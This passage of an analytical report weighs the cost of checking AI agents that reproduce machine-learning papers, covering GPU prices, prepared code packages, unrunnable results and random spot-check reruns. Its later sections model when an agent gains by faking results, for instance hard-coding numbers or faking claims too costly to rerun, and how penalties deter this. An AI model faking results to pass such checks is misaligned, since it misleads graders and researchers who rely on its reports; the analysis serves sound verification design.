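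The table leaves out the cost of graphics processors (GPUs). Each agent had up to 24 hours per paper on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. Renting that much would cost $526 at the $2.74 per GPU-hour buyers were paying in October 2026, or $678 at the median advertised price of $3.53, also from EconoTimes. Either sum is more than five times the average cost per paper of Opus 5's model calls. Both are upper limits, because many sessions finished early and eight of the 36 papers needed no GPU.

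Prices also change quickly. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100's hourly rate on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month before September 7. At those rates, the same 192 GPU-hours would have cost $516 in August and $630 a month later.

ReproBridge-Bench takes its numbers from the agent's own run, so a separate rerun by the grader would use the compute for the experiments a second time. The rerun should take less time than the agent's session because the grader doesn't repeat the debugging. That saving is small for a long experiment, since agents with released code typically took between 30 and 54 minutes to start their first scored run.

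Some experiments don't fit into a day even on eight processors. In one attempt to reproduce LiME, a method for training a model on many tasks at once, the agent, Sonnet 5, needed about 83 minutes to prepare the data and software. The schedule then included 5,949 training steps and an evaluation on 47 datasets. At the speed the agent observed, each variant of the method would have taken between 7 and 92 hours. The agent could report the models' parameter counts, which didn't require finished training, but not their accuracy. A grader with the same machine and time limit couldn't have checked the accuracy either.

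Reference values require several people to reproduce the same paper, which multiplies the compute. If each of the five human reproducers had used as much compute as the agents were allowed, the reference values for one paper would have taken 960 GPU-hours and cost about $2,630. Their labor would add to that, but Wang and colleagues leave it out of their cost figures. Reference values are therefore no cheaper to make than a rubric, and may well be more expensive. As with a rubric, reuse makes them affordable. Wang and colleagues used theirs to grade 24 agent sessions per paper, which would bring the compute cost down to about $110 per session.

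### When a prepared package pays for itself

Agents spend much of their effort finding out how to run the code. In 113 of 144 sessions with released code, the agent had to change the code before it could finish. Preparing the code once and sharing the prepared version could spare later agents and graders this work.

Wang and colleagues had Opus 5 build such packages for all 36 papers. This cost $5,026 in model calls, or $139.61 per paper. The number of rounds needed to recover the cost is

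rounds = cost of building the packages / (cost per round with released code − cost per round with packages)

rounded up, where one round is one attempt at all 36 papers.

| Agent's model | Released code | Prepared packages | Saving per round | Rounds to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3,165 | $2,512 | $653 | 8 |
| Sonnet 5 | $1,726 | $1,317 | $409 | 13 |
| Opus 5 | $3,480 | $2,865 | $615 | 9 |
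| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $392 | $326 | $66 | 77 |

Wang and colleagues give the break-even point for the first three models, and the last row applies the same formula to Gemini. A cheap model saves so little per attempt that lower spending alone would hardly ever cover the cost of the packages. But Gemini also gained the most in accuracy, with its success rate rising from 67.6% to 90.8%, which may be worth more to a developer than $66.

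In each row, the whole cost of the packages is counted against one model. If all four models use the packages, the combined savings are $1,743 per round, and the packages break even in the third round. A benchmark that tests every new model would break even quickly. Someone who wants to check one claim about one paper would spend $139.61 to save at most $18 in model calls.

These sums leave out processors, auditing, maintenance and human labor, and assume constant prices. If packages prevent failed runs, they could save more on processor time than on model calls. But packages could also increase processor use, because an agent that gets past the installation goes on to run the full experiment.

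The saving was larger on CORE-Bench, where the experiments are short. Sonnet 4.5 attempted 45 of the hard tasks, first with the original code and then with packages prepared by Sonnet 5. The cost per successful task fell from $8.43 to $4.34, and the median session from 33 minutes to 14. Part of the drop in cost came from a higher success rate, which rose from 62.2% to 73.3%. The cost per attempt fell less, from about $5.24 to $3.18. These figures exclude the cost of preparing the packages. If a package cost as much as those for the machine-learning papers, it would take around 68 attempts to recover that cost at about $2 saved per attempt. Packages for such small projects are probably cheaper, though.

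### Results that nobody could check

Money doesn't solve every problem. The human reproducers for ReproBridge-Bench tried to check 1,463 measurements, with these outcomes:

| Outcome | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible with the paper, little variation between runs | 701 | 47.9% |
| Compatible with the paper, more variation between runs | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but disagreed with the paper | 183 | 12.5% |
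| Blocked by missing files, software conflicts or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much compute or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Only the last two groups, 251 measurements or 17.2%, could not be run. The experiments behind the 183 measurements that disagreed with the paper worked, so a grader could compare an agent's result with what the five people measured. Wang and colleagues left these 183 out of the benchmark. This is a reasonable precaution, but it removes the cases in which an honest agent would have to contradict a published number.

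Whether a result counts as "blocked" also depends on how much work someone is willing to do. FlashOptim, which presents a more memory-efficient way to train networks, released its optimizer but not the code for training and evaluating the language model in its table. Gemini did not run 18 of the paper's measurements. After Opus 5 added 6,346 lines of code for running the experiments, Gemini reproduced all 18. A grader may therefore be able to check a result that looks blocked, but only after writing much of the experiment, and mistakes in that new code could cause false rejects.

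The table leaves out 14 of the 50 papers that Wang and colleagues sampled. They dropped six mainly because code or data was missing, four because they needed too much computing power, and four because they depended on closed models. Compute was a secondary obstacle for two of the six with missing materials. If the excluded papers had about as many results each as the others, only around half of the results in all 50 papers (36/50 × 70.3%) could serve as targets for a rerun.

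A paper counted as too expensive to rerun if more than half of its main experiments each needed over 100 H100 GPU-hours or more than one machine with eight H100s. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, 100 GPU-hours cost $274, which many laboratories could afford. But a paper with ten such experiments would cost $13,700 if five people each ran all ten.

PaperBench and CORE-Bench exclude similar work. PaperBench also avoids papers that depend on online services likely to change, unless the agent could replace or drop the service. These choices are sensible for a benchmark that others have to use, but they mean that nearly all the evidence on how well reruns work comes from fairly small experiments with available materials. Training a large language model, surveying a thousand people or testing a commercial chatbot that its maker has since withdrawn is much harder to repeat.

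If a grader can't repeat an experiment, the records of the original run become the main evidence. Ding and colleagues checked what had been released for 24 autonomous research systems. Twenty (83%) had public code, but only nine (38%) had public seeds or execution traces. Among the 22 systems built since 2023, the share with public seeds or traces was nearly the same, at 41%. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so a rerun with the same seed should come much closer to the original result. An execution trace records the agent's actions and their results.

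Most of these systems do original research, and the sample is small, so the figures are weak evidence about reproduction agents. Ding and colleagues also recorded only whether files were available, not whether the code still ran. The pattern is still unfortunate, because traces are very easy to save during a run and matter most for experiments that are too expensive to repeat.

### Spot checks

A grader who lacks the resources to rerun everything can rerun a random sample. The aim is to make faking too risky to be worthwhile, even though the grader would not check most fakes.

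Let G be what an agent gains by faking a result that nobody catches, compared with reporting honestly. Let L be what it loses if caught, also compared with reporting honestly. The grader reruns a share a of all claims, and a rerun exposes a fake with probability r. The average gain from faking is

(1 − a × r) × G − a × r × L

This is negative, so faking stops paying, when

a > G / (r × (G + L))

Suppose again that an honest report of a failed leaf classifier earns 5 points, a successful fake 10 and a detected fake 0. Then G and L are both 5. One available figure for r is 0.795, the share of the invalid results in ReproBridge-Bench that the Codex auditor found. With that figure, the grader would have to check more than 1 / (0.795 × 2), or 63%, of all claims.

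That is a lot for a spot check. At the ceiling of $526 per paper, checking 63 of 100 claims would cost about $33,000 in processor time, compared with $52,600 for all of them. The required share falls quickly if being caught costs more:

| Loss if caught | Share to check if r = 0.795 | Share to check if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No share is enough | No share is enough |
| Equal to the gain | 63% | No share is enough |
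| 4 times the gain | 25% | 67% |
| 9 times the gain | 13% | 33% |

The third row uses the scoring rule that gives an honest agent 8 points for correctly explaining why the experiment failed. A successful fake then gains only 2 points, and a detected one loses 8. The grader needs to check 26 of 100 claims, which costs up to $13,700. Rewarding honest reports of failure saves more than half of the compute, provided the grader can verify the explanations cheaply.

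The value of r is the weakest part of the calculation. The Codex auditor worked from the records of the agent's run and didn't rerun anything. A plain rerun could do much worse because it doesn't expose hard-coded numbers. Unless someone also reads the code, the second column of percentages may be closer to the truth. The 79.5% is also based on only 39 invalid results. Even if those were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 65% and 89%, which would put the required share between 56% and 78% in the example with equal gain and loss.

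The formula also assumes that

- the grader chooses at random, and the agent can't tell which claims the grader will check;
- every claim the grader doesn't check receives full credit;
- the agent, or the training process that shapes it, responds to the average score;
- an honest agent never loses points through a false accusation.

The last assumption is nearly true for the auditors in ReproBridge-Bench, which wrongly flagged about 0.5% of valid results. But if a grader raises the penalty in order to rerun less work, each wrong flag does more harm.

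Spot checks, which rerun a random sample of submissions, are useful to a developer who trains an agent on thousands of tasks or a benchmark that publishes average scores. They don't help someone who needs to know whether a particular claim holds if that claim wasn't in the sample. Mechanical checks take almost no time or compute, so a grader can run them on every submission and use random reruns to look for fakes that the mechanical checks would miss.

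An agent can often recognize claims that nobody can rerun in full, such as a result that took hundreds of processors a month to produce. If the grader samples only from the claims it can rerun, the others have no chance of being rerun, and no penalty will deter the agent from faking them. The grader could instead read the records of every claim it can't rerun in full, or rerun a small part chosen after the agent has submitted its work, such as one training stage from a saved checkpoint. A claim that allows neither check should stay marked as unverified, regardless of how the judge rates the code.
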